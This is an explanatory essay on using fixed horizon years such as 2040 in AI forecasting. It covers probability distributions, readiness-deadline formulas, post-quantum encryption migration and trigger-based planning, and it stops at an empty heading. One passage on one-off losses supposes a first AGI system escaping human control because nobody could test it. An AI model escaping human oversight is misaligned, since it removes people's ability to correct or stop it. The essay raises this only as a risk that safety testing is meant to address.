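# Horizon years such as 2040 in long-range AI forecasting: the case for and against planning by fixed dates

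## What a horizon year is and why planners use one

A horizon year is a calendar year, fixed in advance, that marks how far ahead a forecast, scenario or plan extends. Someone who picks 2040 need not expect anything in particular to happen that year.

Governments plan schools, cities and weapons this way, and people who work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the practice. A ministry planning schools for 2040 has a fair idea of how many children there will be, but one using the same date to prepare for machines able to do most human work does not know whether those machines will arrive in 2029, in 2055 or at all.

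### Four uses of a year

Forecasters use a year as a cut-off when they ask, for example, how likely AI is to match people at nearly all cognitive work by the end of 2040. A cut-off of 2039 or 2041 would have worked about as well. Questions about AI's effects can also have a date. Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, asked a nonrandom group of technology experts how life would have changed by 2040. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good to privacy and to politics, and more than half expected more good than harm for health care and transport. The experts did not have to say when, or whether, any particular kind of AI would arrive, so the 2040 in the title is not a predicted arrival date.

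A year can also be the setting of a scenario. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers five accounts of the world in 2030. They range from one in which AI progress has slowed and machines outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks to one in which machines outperform experts at virtually all of them. The office gives no likelihoods and says the scenarios are not predictions. Two other scenarios, AI 2027 and AI 2040, have the year in their names.

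A target year is the date by which someone intends to achieve a result, or until which they intend to prevent one. A government that promises an AI tutor in every school by 2030 has set a target year. States would also set one if they agreed to let nobody build superintelligent machines before 2040. People base targets on what they want and intend to do, which may have little to do with what they expect to happen.

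A deadline for being ready also depends on what planners expect to happen. Suppose a regulator wants working safety tests by the end of 2030 because it thinks the systems it needs to test could exist soon afterwards. To know when to start, it has to count back from that date by the lead time (how long it takes from deciding to start until the tests work).

Forecasts, scenarios, targets and preparation deadlines can all use the same year, but they are judged differently once it passes. Suppose 2030 ends and AI still cannot match people at most cognitive work. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance that it would by then can now score that forecast. Scenario writers who made no claim about likelihood were not wrong. A government that promised such a system by 2030 has failed, while a regulator that finished its tests on time has them ready before they are needed.

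### Which event the year refers to

A probability "by 2040" needs an event, and three terms come up again and again.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Exact definitions vary, and the differences can move a forecast by years. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a study for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as a program or collection of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) uses a looser definition from Wikipedia, a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human being can. A system that could do every task, but at ten times the human wage, would meet only the second definition.

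Transformative AI is a term about effects. Karnofsky, who helped to set Open Philanthropy's priorities, used it for AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. A longer version of the definition lists three ways to qualify:

- AI could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
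- AI could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.

Only the second comes close to AGI. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before AGI, through systems that are very good at a few important things and poor at others.

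Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition Karnofsky quotes. Because this is a higher bar than AGI, forecasters normally give it a later year.

Even after choosing a term, a forecaster has to decide which moment the date marks. Open Philanthropy has explained that when it discusses the coming decades, it means when an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution becomes more or less locked in, which may be long before most people feel it. On this view, the industrial revolution's eventual effect may have been all but certain by 1810. Two people who expect the same course of events can therefore name years decades apart because they are dating different moments.

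### One belief, several headlines

A point prediction gives a single date for an event, as in "AGI will arrive in 2035". A full probability distribution gives each year its own chance and leaves some chance for "never". The probability of the event by a given year is the sum of the chances for every year up to and including that one. The figures below are invented to illustrate an AGI forecast made at the end of 2026.

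| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | Added since the row above | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 20 points | 5 points |
| 2035 | 50% | 30 points | 6 points |
| 2040 | 70% | 20 points | 4 points |
| 2050 | 85% | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| Later or never | | 15 points | |

The median year is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, here 2035. The modal year is the single most likely year. The forecast's four points don't determine it, but the chance per year is highest between 2031 and 2035, so suppose the forecaster picks 2032 and gives it 7%. The modal year often comes before the median in AI forecasts, here by three years, because the probability before the median has to fit into a few years, while the probability after it can spread over decades. Even though 2032 is the most likely year, the forecaster thinks AGI is very unlikely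 to arrive then. The forecast has no average year, because it gives some probability to AGI never arriving.

If a journalist asked this forecaster when AGI will come, they could honestly give at least three answers: "2035", "70% by 2040", or "a one in five chance by 2030".

The same AGI forecast can sound like different beliefs depending on how it is stated. A listener who takes "2035" for a point prediction will suppose that little will happen before then and that the matter will be over soon after. "70% by 2040" sounds confident but remote, and a minister could take it to mean that there are fourteen years left to prepare. "A one in five chance by 2030" sounds like a warning, since 2030 is four years away and few people would board a plane with a one in five chance of crashing. The forecaster could also have given a 30% chance of no AGI by 2040 and sounded like a sceptic.

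The median also moves later as time passes without AGI. If 2035 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the half of the probability that lay before that date drops to zero and the other half doubles. The chance of AGI by 2040 is now 20/50, or 40%. The new median is the year in which the old curve reached 75%, which is 2044 if the chance is even across the 2040s. The forecaster's answer moves from 2035 to 2044, which looks like a change of mind but follows from their original distribution.

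### Why planners name a year anyway

An early version of the basic argument appears in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They pointed out that public policy on education, urban renewal and weapons already reached ten to fifty years ahead. Such policies depend on guesses about the future, even if nobody writes them down. Gordon and Helmer thought it better to collect those guesses systematically from experts than to leave them implicit.

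Budgets and laws need dates as well. The sociologist Daniel Bell, in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), reckoned that rebuilding American cities took a cycle of thirty-five years, and complained that Congress had no capital budget and set aside no money for commitments of that length. The strategist Herman Kahn, in the recorded talk *The Year 2000*, judged ten years too short for many problems of poor countries and race relations, and thirty-three about right. This is a good argument for a long horizon, but the length depends on how long the work takes. It gives no reason to expect an outside event such as AGI to happen on the same schedule.

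Kahn also thought that setting targets for a horizon year could help morale. By Kahn's account, a friend drafting a speech for President Johnson wanted to promise to close the gap between rich and poor countries, or at least to narrow it or keep it from growing. No programme could do any of these, and a promise to slow the gap's growth, though accurate, would have inspired nobody. Kahn suggested instead tripling Latin America's income per head by the year 2000, which seemed feasible and was something people could work for.

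Forecasts are easy to compare when everyone gives a probability for the same date. If one forecaster says "70% by 2040" and another says "my median is 2038", readers can't tell how much they disagree about 2040, because the second forecaster's probability for that year could be anything from 50% up. A date also lets others score the forecast later. "70% by the end of 2040" can be checked when the year ends, but "AGI is coming" has no deadline. Scoring takes many forecasts, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, so a single result proves little. It also requires clearly defined events, and Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that could only develop gradually.

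Scenario writers have a more practical reason for fixing a year. The Government Office for Science wants departments to use its five scenarios for 2030 as a shared baseline, so that teams working on jobs and security test their policies against the same futures. It also described outcomes by 2030, such as which cognitive tasks people still do better than machines, because descriptions of particular AI models would soon have become outdated.

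Objections to horizon years are almost as old as the practice of using them. Naming a single year makes a guess look like a measurement. It also draws attention away from the possibility that the event will come well before the date, when nothing is ready, or well after it, when the money may have run out. And if the year passes without the event, the public may stop listening to the people who named that year, even if they never said the event was more likely than not to happen by then.

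### From the year 2000 to the year 2036

Helmer (1967) wrote in *Analysis of the Future* that planning agencies had taken a new attitude in the 1960s, extending their horizons and replacing hunches with analysis. An early product of this attitude was RAND's 1964 study, for which Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 replied, and sorted them into six panels on subjects such as automation, space and the prevention of war. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, without meeting. Between rounds, the experimenters told the members what the others had said and asked those who disagreed for their reasons. This procedure is called the Delphi method, and a critical review by RAND later noted that organisations in many countries had published hundreds of such studies.

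The panel first estimated the chance of each scientific breakthrough occurring in a series of time intervals. Gordon and Helmer converted each person's answers into a "50%-year", or median year, and then took the median across the panel. For reliable weather forecasts it was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988. Later rounds asked directly for the years by which the chance reached 50% and 90%. Finally, Gordon and Helmer used the medians to sketch the world in 1984 and in 2000. Years had been the panel's estimates, but here they were fixed dates for scenarios, and the sketches left out most of the percentages. For example, they wrote that by 2000 men will have landed on Mars.

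One item on the automation panel's list resembles a modern AI forecast. The panel estimated when a machine would be able to answer the questions on a standard IQ test, printed in English, and score above 150. The final median was 1990, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1984 and 2000.

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged more uncertainty than their sketches suggest. On average, the middle half of the answers spanned about as many years as there were between the present and the median. For an event with a median year of 2000, the middle half would run from roughly 1988 to 2024. The year by which respondents considered an event 90% likely tended to be 1.8 times as far off as the year by which they considered it 50% likely. For 2100, Gordon and Helmer said they were not reporting a consensus and listed only what thoughtful people found conceivable.

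The American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up its *Commission on the Year 2000* in 1964. Bell chaired it, and Kahn was a member. Bell was wary of the attention it attracted. He thought much of that attention came from the magic of a round number, and that the press was raising more expectations than anyone could meet when no reliable method of prediction existed even for technology. In his view, the commission's serious work was defining alternatives.

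Kahn and Anthony Wiener tried to do that in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which Muehlhauser (2017), writing for Open Philanthropy, called one of the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Time's review, *The Shape of Tomorrow*, described the book as a multiple hypothesis meant to accommodate every plausible future. Home computers were among the probable developments, and robot athletes at the Olympics were among the less likely ones. The book also listed a hundred technical innovations "very likely" in the last third of the century. The RAND panels had given each invention its own year, but Kahn and Wiener gave all hundred the same one, which made the forecasts easy to check. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that fewer than half had come true in time.

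By the late 1970s, some of the enthusiasm had faded. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, conceded that long-range forecasts were often inaccurate. It argued that a forecast is still useful if it helps planners distinguish uncertainty they can reduce from uncertainty they have to live with.

Karnofsky's statement of May 2016 belongs to the same tradition, but uses a window instead of a single year. Karnofsky wrote that very high uncertainty was the only defensible position on when transformative AI would come, but gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within the next 20 years. Karnofsky held that figure with moderate confidence and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. The estimate relied more on long discussions with a few technical advisers than on off-the-cuff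 expert surveys, and Karnofsky later acknowledged on the blog Cold Takes that no robust expert consensus supported claims of this kind. Without the 10% estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not as high a priority.

Five years later, Davidson replaced the window with a date and estimated the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, explaining in a footnote that this year made the result easier to compare with Karnofsky's. The method treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed trial. Its simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial, after *n* failures and no successes, at 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of sixteen more in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected that figure because the rule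 implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. Assuming a first-year chance of 1 in 300 instead gives 4%. Davidson then counted the number of researchers and the amount of computing as trials too, which gave a central estimate of 8% and a range of 1% to 18%.

Davidson's 8% and Karnofsky's "at least 10%" are less comparable than their shared year, 2036, makes them seem. Davidson was estimating the chance of AGI at human cost, which is narrower than transformative AI, and the 8% was a starting point that deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI.

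## Decision models: what a fixed year does to a plan when the arrival date is uncertain

The earlier invented forecast gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by 2035, 70% by 2040 and 85% by 2050. A regulator who accepts it wants working safety tests before AGI arrives, and sets the median year, 2035, as the deadline. AGI then has a 50% chance of arriving before the tests are ready. If it does, the tests will be 4.3 years late on average, assuming the chance of arrival is spread evenly within each period of the forecast.

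The median arrival date would be the right deadline if each year late did the same harm as each year early. That seems unlikely for safety tests. Having the tests ready a year too soon costs a year's salaries and upkeep, while a year of AGI without tests could do far more damage.

### Choosing the year to be ready

Let *a* be the cost of each year in which the tests are ready and AGI has not arrived, and *b* the cost of each year in which AGI has arrived and the tests are not ready. Suppose the regulator plans to be ready in year *q* and wonders whether to put it off a little longer. If AGI has not arrived by *q*, the delay saves money at a rate of *a* per year. If it has, the delay does harm at a rate of *b* per year. Write *F(q)* for the probability of arrival by *q*. The delay is worthwhile as long as *a* × (1 − *F(q)*) is larger than *b* × *F(q)*, so the best year is the one in which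 the two are equal:

*F(q)* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to running factories and supply chains, know this rule from the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to order tomorrow's papers without knowing how many people will want one, and the right number depends on how the cost of an unsold paper compares with the cost of a missed sale.

The table applies the rule to the invented forecast. The last column subtracts a lead time of six years.

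| A year late costs | Aim for an arrival probability of | Be ready by the end of | Start by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as much as a year early | 10% | 2028 | 2022 |
| 4 times as much | 20% | 2030 | 2024 |
| The same | 50% | 2035 | 2029 |
| 0.43 times as much | 70% | 2040 | 2034 |

So 2040 is the right deadline only for a planner for whom being ready a year early is about 2.3 times as bad as being ready a year late. A government deciding when to retrain a large workforce might be in that position, since it would be paying to train people for jobs that don't exist yet, but a regulator of dangerous systems is very unlikely to be.

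Two of the start dates have already passed. A regulator that weighs lateness four times as heavily should have begun in 2024, and at the end of 2026 its best option is to begin at once. The tests will then be ready at the end of 2032, with a 32% chance that AGI has already arrived.

The formula assumes that the planner will prepare at some point and gives the date to be ready by. Whether to prepare at all is a separate decision, which depends partly on how much of the last 15% of the forecast's probability is assigned to "never".

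It also assumes that harm builds up year by year, but some harm happens all at once. If the first AGI system escapes human control because nobody could test it, it makes little difference whether the tests were one year late or five. Call this one-off loss *L*. In this case, delaying readiness by a year does damage only if AGI arrives during that year, so the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of arrival in that year, given that AGI has not arrived earlier, is below *a*/*L*. In the invented forecast, this chance never falls below 5% before the end of 2050. A planner whose one-off loss is more than twenty times the yearly cost of readiness should therefore be ready as soon as possible, and doesn't need to know the median.

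Some people hope to choose the arrival date too, by agreeing to hold superintelligence off until a target year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) calculates how long people alive today should want to wait if waiting makes the launch safer. In the basic model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if the launch doesn't kill everyone. Each year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe, but more people die of ordinary causes while they wait. On these figures, when the risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about two percentage points.

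Bostrom finds that the best delay before launch is usually under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon removes most of the risk and slow progress means that waiting reduces the risk very little. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and notes that very long delays can be best in theory if future generations count too. The model gives a length of delay, so converting it to a calendar year requires knowing when developers could first launch the system.

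### A median that moves away

The median arrival date moves later as long as AGI has not arrived, which matters to anyone who ties a plan to it. If 2030 ends without AGI, 80 of the original 100 percentage points of probability remain. Of these, 50 fall before the end of 2040, so the probability of AGI by then drops from 70% to 50/80, or 62.5%. The new median is the date when the original curve reached 60%, which is about the middle of 2038 if the probability is spread evenly from 2036 to 2040.

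| No AGI by the end of | Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 | Median | Years left until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70% | End of 2035 | 9.0 |
| 2030 | 62.5% | Mid-2038 | 7.5 |
| 2033 | 52% | Autumn 2040 | 6.8 |
| 2035 | 40% | Spring 2044 | 8.3 |
| 2040 | 0% | End of 2050 | 10.0 |

A forecaster who still gave 2035 as the median at the end of 2030 would now think AGI was closer than their original forecast implied. Anyone comparing two forecasts by the same person therefore has to work out how far the median should have moved just because time passed without AGI, and count only the remaining difference as a change of view.

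A receding median can also keep a plan from ever starting. If the regulator, with its six-year lead time, waits to begin work until the median is six years away, it never begins between 2026 and 2040, because the median never gets closer than about 6.7 years. Yet the original forecast gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving in that period.

Whether this is a mistake depends again on *a* and *b*. A planner who can revise the plan every year should compare starting now with starting a year later. Starting now is better if the chance of arrival within the lead time is more than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If being late is as bad as being early, that threshold is 50%, and continuing to wait is consistent. If being late is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. The chance of AGI within six years is 32% at the end of 2026 and, if AGI hasn't arrived, stays at 30% or more until 2040, so this planner should start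 now. The revised rule depends only on a probability over the next six years, not on a calendar year.

### What a cut-off leaves out

A horizon year can also harm a plan when it marks the end of a model, because the model gives no weight to anything that happens after that year. Many climate models stop at 2100, and a planner working on AI might stop at 2040 because forecasts beyond that seem too speculative.

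A fixed end year makes slow work look worse than it is. For example, a research programme that finishes at the end of 2038 and is useful only if AGI arrives later would have an 8% chance of being useful in a model that ends in 2040, and a 23% chance in one that runs to 2050. The earlier cut-off leaves out almost two thirds of the benefit. For a programme that finishes at the end of 2030, it leaves out less than a quarter. A funder using the 2040 model to choose between the two programmes would tend to favour the faster one even if the slower one were better.

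A fixed end year most distorts the decisions closest to it. In a model that ends in December 2040, money in the bank, trained staff and working laboratories have no value after that date, so the optimal plan spends the money and dismisses the staff during the last few years. Modellers usually deal with this by assigning a value to whatever remains at the end, or by moving the end date later until the early decisions stop changing.

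Scenario exercises can also ignore the years after the horizon. If every scenario has AGI arriving by 2040, the exercise leaves out the 30% chance that it doesn't. Scaling the other 70% up to 100% moves the median from the end of 2035 to the middle of 2033. Someone who plans with these scenarios will hurry more than their own forecast justifies.

### When a finite horizon is enough

Operations research offers a good defence of planning only up to a finite date. Bes and Sethi (1988), in *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons*, studied decisions that managers make repeatedly under uncertainty, such as how much to produce each month. Under certain conditions, information about what happens after some date *T* would not change today's best decision, and they call *T* a forecast horizon.

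If costs in any one year have an upper limit and the planner discounts future costs by a fixed percentage per year, all costs after *T* have a combined present value of at most some amount *R*, which shrinks as *T* moves further away. For each action available today, the planner works out the lowest total cost up to *T*. If the best action beats the next best by more than *R*, nothing that happens after *T* can reverse their order, so the planner can choose the best action without looking further ahead.

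This supports rolling-horizon planning, in which a company plans ten years ahead, carries out only the first year, and then makes a new ten-year plan. A plan made in 2026 runs to 2036, and the next one runs to 2037. An organisation that keeps 2040 as its horizon, by contrast, looks fourteen years ahead in 2026 but only four in 2036. By then, the cut-off is distorting decisions it has to make immediately.

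The result gives little support to 2040 as a horizon for AI, because the date *T* is an output of the calculation and differs from one decision to another. A hiring decision might depend only on the next three years, while a decision to build a power station might depend on the next forty.

The argument also depends heavily on the discount rate. If a constant yearly cost runs forever and is discounted at 10% a year, 26% of its present value falls after 2040 and only 1% after about 2075. At 2% a year, 76% falls after 2040, and the share takes more than two centuries to drop to 1%. The argument doesn't apply for people who don't discount the welfare of future generations at all.

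The harm has no obvious upper limit if the event might be human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. When two actions are almost equally good, even a small amount of distant harm or benefit can determine which is better.

Rolling plans also have a weakness. If the plan always covers the next ten years, a project that takes twelve years to produce any benefit looks like a waste of money every year, so the organisation never begins it.

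### Early arrivals or late ones

Planners who use the whole distribution of arrival dates still have to decide which part of it deserves the most effort. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time*, argued for giving extra weight to early dates, even if they are fairly unlikely. Work that would help if AGI arrives early can only happen now, whereas if AGI arrives late, many more people will have worked on the problem by then and each additional person will make less difference.

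The invented forecast is a convenient test because it gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027–2030 and the same chance of arriving in 2036–2040. Suppose that 1,000 people work on safety in 2027 and that their number grows by 10% a year. They will have done about 4,600 person-years of work by the end of 2030 and about 28,000 by the end of 2040. If every doubling of the total is equally valuable, an extra person-year of work now is worth about six times as much if AGI arrives at the end of 2030 as if it arrives at the end of 2040.

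The value of much work depends on when AGI arrives. Training researchers, building institutions and negotiating treaties may take ten years to pay off, and are nearly worthless if AGI arrives in three. In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best time to do work depends on what the work does. People working long before a danger appears don't know what form it will take and may solve the wrong problem, so targeted technical work is often better left until later. Work that sets the direction of a field or makes it grow is better done early, because its effects have time to build up.

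In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) considered which problems people could leave to advanced AI. If AI systems will soon be able to do most research, problems that can wait for them may not deserve much human work today. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that only some problems can wait, because others will arrive before AI can help with them or will become harder to solve once certain institutions and power relations are established.

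Cotton-Barratt's argument about neglect seems right for quick work, and Ord's about growth seems right for slow work, so planners need to know how long a project takes to become useful. People often misuse the median by treating it as a deadline. A project that will be complete at the end of 2036 falls a year after the median of the invented forecast, yet it still has a 46% chance of being complete before AGI. Abandoning it for a worse project that ends in 2030 makes sense only if the worse project's higher chance of being in time, 80%, makes up for its lower value.

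Some campaigners for a pause in AI development go further and say that date estimates rarely change what anyone should do. They argue that the danger is already close enough to justify acting, and that a plan needing revision with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with. The readiness formula partly supports them. A regulator with a six-year lead time, for which being late is four times as bad as being early, should start now if the 20% point of its forecast falls by the end of 2032. A study that moved that point from 2030 to 2032 would not change the regulator's decision.

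Date estimates still matter for some decisions. By the same arithmetic, if new evidence moved the 20% point to 2045, the regulator could wait until 2039 and spend the money on something else. A funder choosing between a three-year project and a fifteen-year one also needs some idea of the dates. A government that has not decided whether AGI deserves attention may need a forecast before it will act, even if people who have worked on the subject for years would learn little from it.

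### A worked case: replacing the world's encryption

Governments and companies already face deadlines in planning for a technology whose arrival date is uncertain. Banks, websites and messaging services protect data with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and lets a recipient check who signed a document. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the problems that most systems rely on. Nobody is known to have built one that large, and nobody knows when someone will. The American standards agency NIST published the first replacement methods, called post-quantum cryptography, in 2024.

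A spy can copy encrypted messages today, store them and read them once a quantum computer exists. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, accordingly argued that systems whose data must stay confidential for a long time need to change sooner than others. The rule that bears Mosca's name uses three lengths of time. *X* is how long the data has to remain secret, *Y* is how long the switch to new cryptography takes, and *Z* is how long it will be until someone can break the old kind. An organisation is late if

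*X* + *Y* > *Z*

Suppose a hospital has to keep records secret for ten years and needs five years to switch. If it starts at the end of 2026, it sends its last vulnerable record at the end of 2031, and that record has to stay secret until the end of 2041. If a quantum computer arrives before then, the hospital is already late. The regulator also had to allow for a lead time, but the hospital has to add the secrecy lifetime to it.

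Signatures are different because a system for checking identities only has to be secure at the moment of the check, as Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft report for NIST. Copying an old login does not help an attacker who learns to forge new ones in 2040. For these systems *X* is roughly zero and the planner can concentrate on *Y*. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) models the switch for the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum, which depend on signatures. If they start in 2026, they finish between 2029 and 2031, well before even an optimistic arrival date of 2035. In this model, they finish too late only if a quantum computer arrives early and they delay the start until about 2033.

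Mosca's rule is exact only if *Z* is known. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) avoids choosing a single value by testing each network service against arrival in 5, 10 and 15 years, which it calls scenarios rather than predictions. A service that needs seven years of secrecy and three years to migrate gets the highest urgency score, 5, if the machine arrives in 5 years, 2.5 if it takes 10, and 0 if it takes 15. The arrival date makes no difference to a service whose data must stay secret for 25 years, which scores 5 in all three scenarios.

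*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) concludes more strongly that any significant probability of a break within the secrecy period makes it rational to switch today. This goes too far because it ignores the cost of switching. A 2% chance of losing trivial data would not justify replacing expensive equipment early. Models that include costs also disagree. According to *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026), a comparison of four kinds of model by Baradziej traced their conflicting advice to how they represent the arrival date, which discount rate they use, and whether they count harm when a message is intercepted or only when someone reads it.

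A 2022 American presidential memorandum set a target of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. Lead time seems to explain that year better than any forecast of quantum computing. Moody and colleagues note that going from a new cryptographic standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years. A transition starting in 2024 would therefore finish between 2034 and 2044, so 2035 is close to the earliest date that experience suggests is possible.

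A single date for everyone carries very different risks for different data. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of how to measure cryptographic security, checks the 2035 migration date against a set of estimates of when a quantum computer will arrive. The risk of exposure is about 18% for data that must stay secret for 5 years and about 83% for data that must stay secret for 30. These figures allow three years for migration on top of 2035. If everyone finished by 2035, both risks would be somewhat lower, but the gap would remain. Moody and colleagues acknowledge that systems with long-lived secrets may have to move earlier.

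In June 2026 the government brought part of the schedule forward, and news reports gave conflicting accounts of the change. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that an executive order had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that the order gave agencies until 2035. The order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), does not mention 2035. It requires the most important civilian federal systems to use the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The later date for signatures fits the threat, since a spy gains nothing by storing them. Two days later, budget director Russell Vought sent agencies instructions, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), which still give them until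 2035 to finish with the remaining systems. Neither document sets these deadlines for national security systems.

All of these dates were about quantum computers, but in December 2026 a different threat appeared. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had independently come across mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure the internet. The flaws are as old as the methods. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government before announcing the flaws and are withholding their own methods.

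Three days earlier, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new methods, Matishak and Martin report. Eight large technology companies backed faster migration that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), without naming a date. In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre still kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems are to switch by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that the deadlines "aren't optional", and that doubts about whether quantum computers will ever arrive are no excuse for missing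 them.

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their own dates much more sharply. They had planned to finish switching several years from now, but Anthropic now gives the first half of 2027 as the date for both companies, with critical systems earlier. They changed the schedule in response to an event that no official timetable had listed as a trigger.

The owner of a secret needs to know when anyone could read it, by any method, but most planners had estimated Mosca's *Z* by asking when someone would build a large quantum computer. Suppose that quantum computers have a 10% chance of breaking a code by 2030 and that new mathematics has an independent 10% chance. The chance that the code is broken by 2030 is then 19%, so a planner who considers only quantum computers will choose too late a date.

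The replacements may not last forever either. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack against two of NIST's new standards. Otto reports that the attack poses no practical danger but left the company somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics over the long run. This is a reason to make the next replacement quicker as well as to finish the current one. Vought tells agencies to build systems that let them change the cryptographic method in a settings file, without rewriting the software. That shortens *Y*, and an organisation that can switch in months has much less need to know which year it will have to switch.

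## Plans tied to warning signs instead of years

An organisation that has to replace its encryption can set a year for finishing. It can also decide in advance to switch immediately if anyone finds a serious flaw in the current methods. The discovery is then a trigger, an observable event that sets off a planned action. For people preparing for advanced AI, triggers are the main alternative to a deadline. They cannot replace the year in a forecast, which needs a date so that someone can score it.

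### Planning without a forecast

Planners in other fields worked out how to tie plans to warning signs before AI developers adopted the approach. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a method called robust decision making, in which planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

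The planner lists the available actions and generates many plausible futures, usually by running a computer model with different combinations of assumptions. The planner then works out how each action would turn out in each future. A common measure is regret, which is how much worse an action does than the best one for that future. The planner looks for what the bad futures have in common, changes the plan to cope with them, and runs the model again.

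Here is a very small version, with invented costs in billions of dollars. Each cost includes the money spent on safety tests and the harm done if the tests are missing.

| Plan | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2040 | No AGI this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Build the full testing programme now | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Keep a small team and expand it at a warning sign | 35 | 25 | 15 |

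Doing nothing can cost 80 more than the best plan for whichever future occurs, and building everything now can cost 60 more. The small team costs at most 15 more, which makes it the most robust of the three, and this comparison doesn't require estimating how likely each future is. But the small team's cost of 35 in the first column assumes that the warning sign comes early enough for the team to expand. If it doesn't, the cost could be close to 100.

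*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) applies this approach to climate policy. A government that orders deep cuts in emissions doesn't know what they will cost. The paper suggests a safety valve that keeps the cuts going but stops them from becoming too expensive. The government sets a cost limit beforehand, monitors the cost, and eases the requirement if the cost passes the limit. Planners call an indicator like the cost a signpost, and the limit is the trigger.

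Dutch researchers developed a related method, described by Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. The planner lists possible actions and finds the conditions under which each one stops meeting its objective, called its adaptation tipping point. The planner then works out which other actions could replace it at that point and draws the possible routes, often in a diagram resembling a metro map. According to Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, the finished plan contains the first actions to take, the options to keep open, and the signals for switching to them.

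Suppose a dyke protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 cm, after which the town needs a storm barrier that takes 20 years to build. The town council can measure the water and start building when the rise reaches 30 cm, without knowing whether it will reach 50 cm in 2060 or 2110. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, the barrier is finished just in time. If the rise speeds up to 2 cm a year, the town goes ten years without protection. The council therefore still has to guess how fast the sea will rise when it chooses the trigger.

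### If-then commitments

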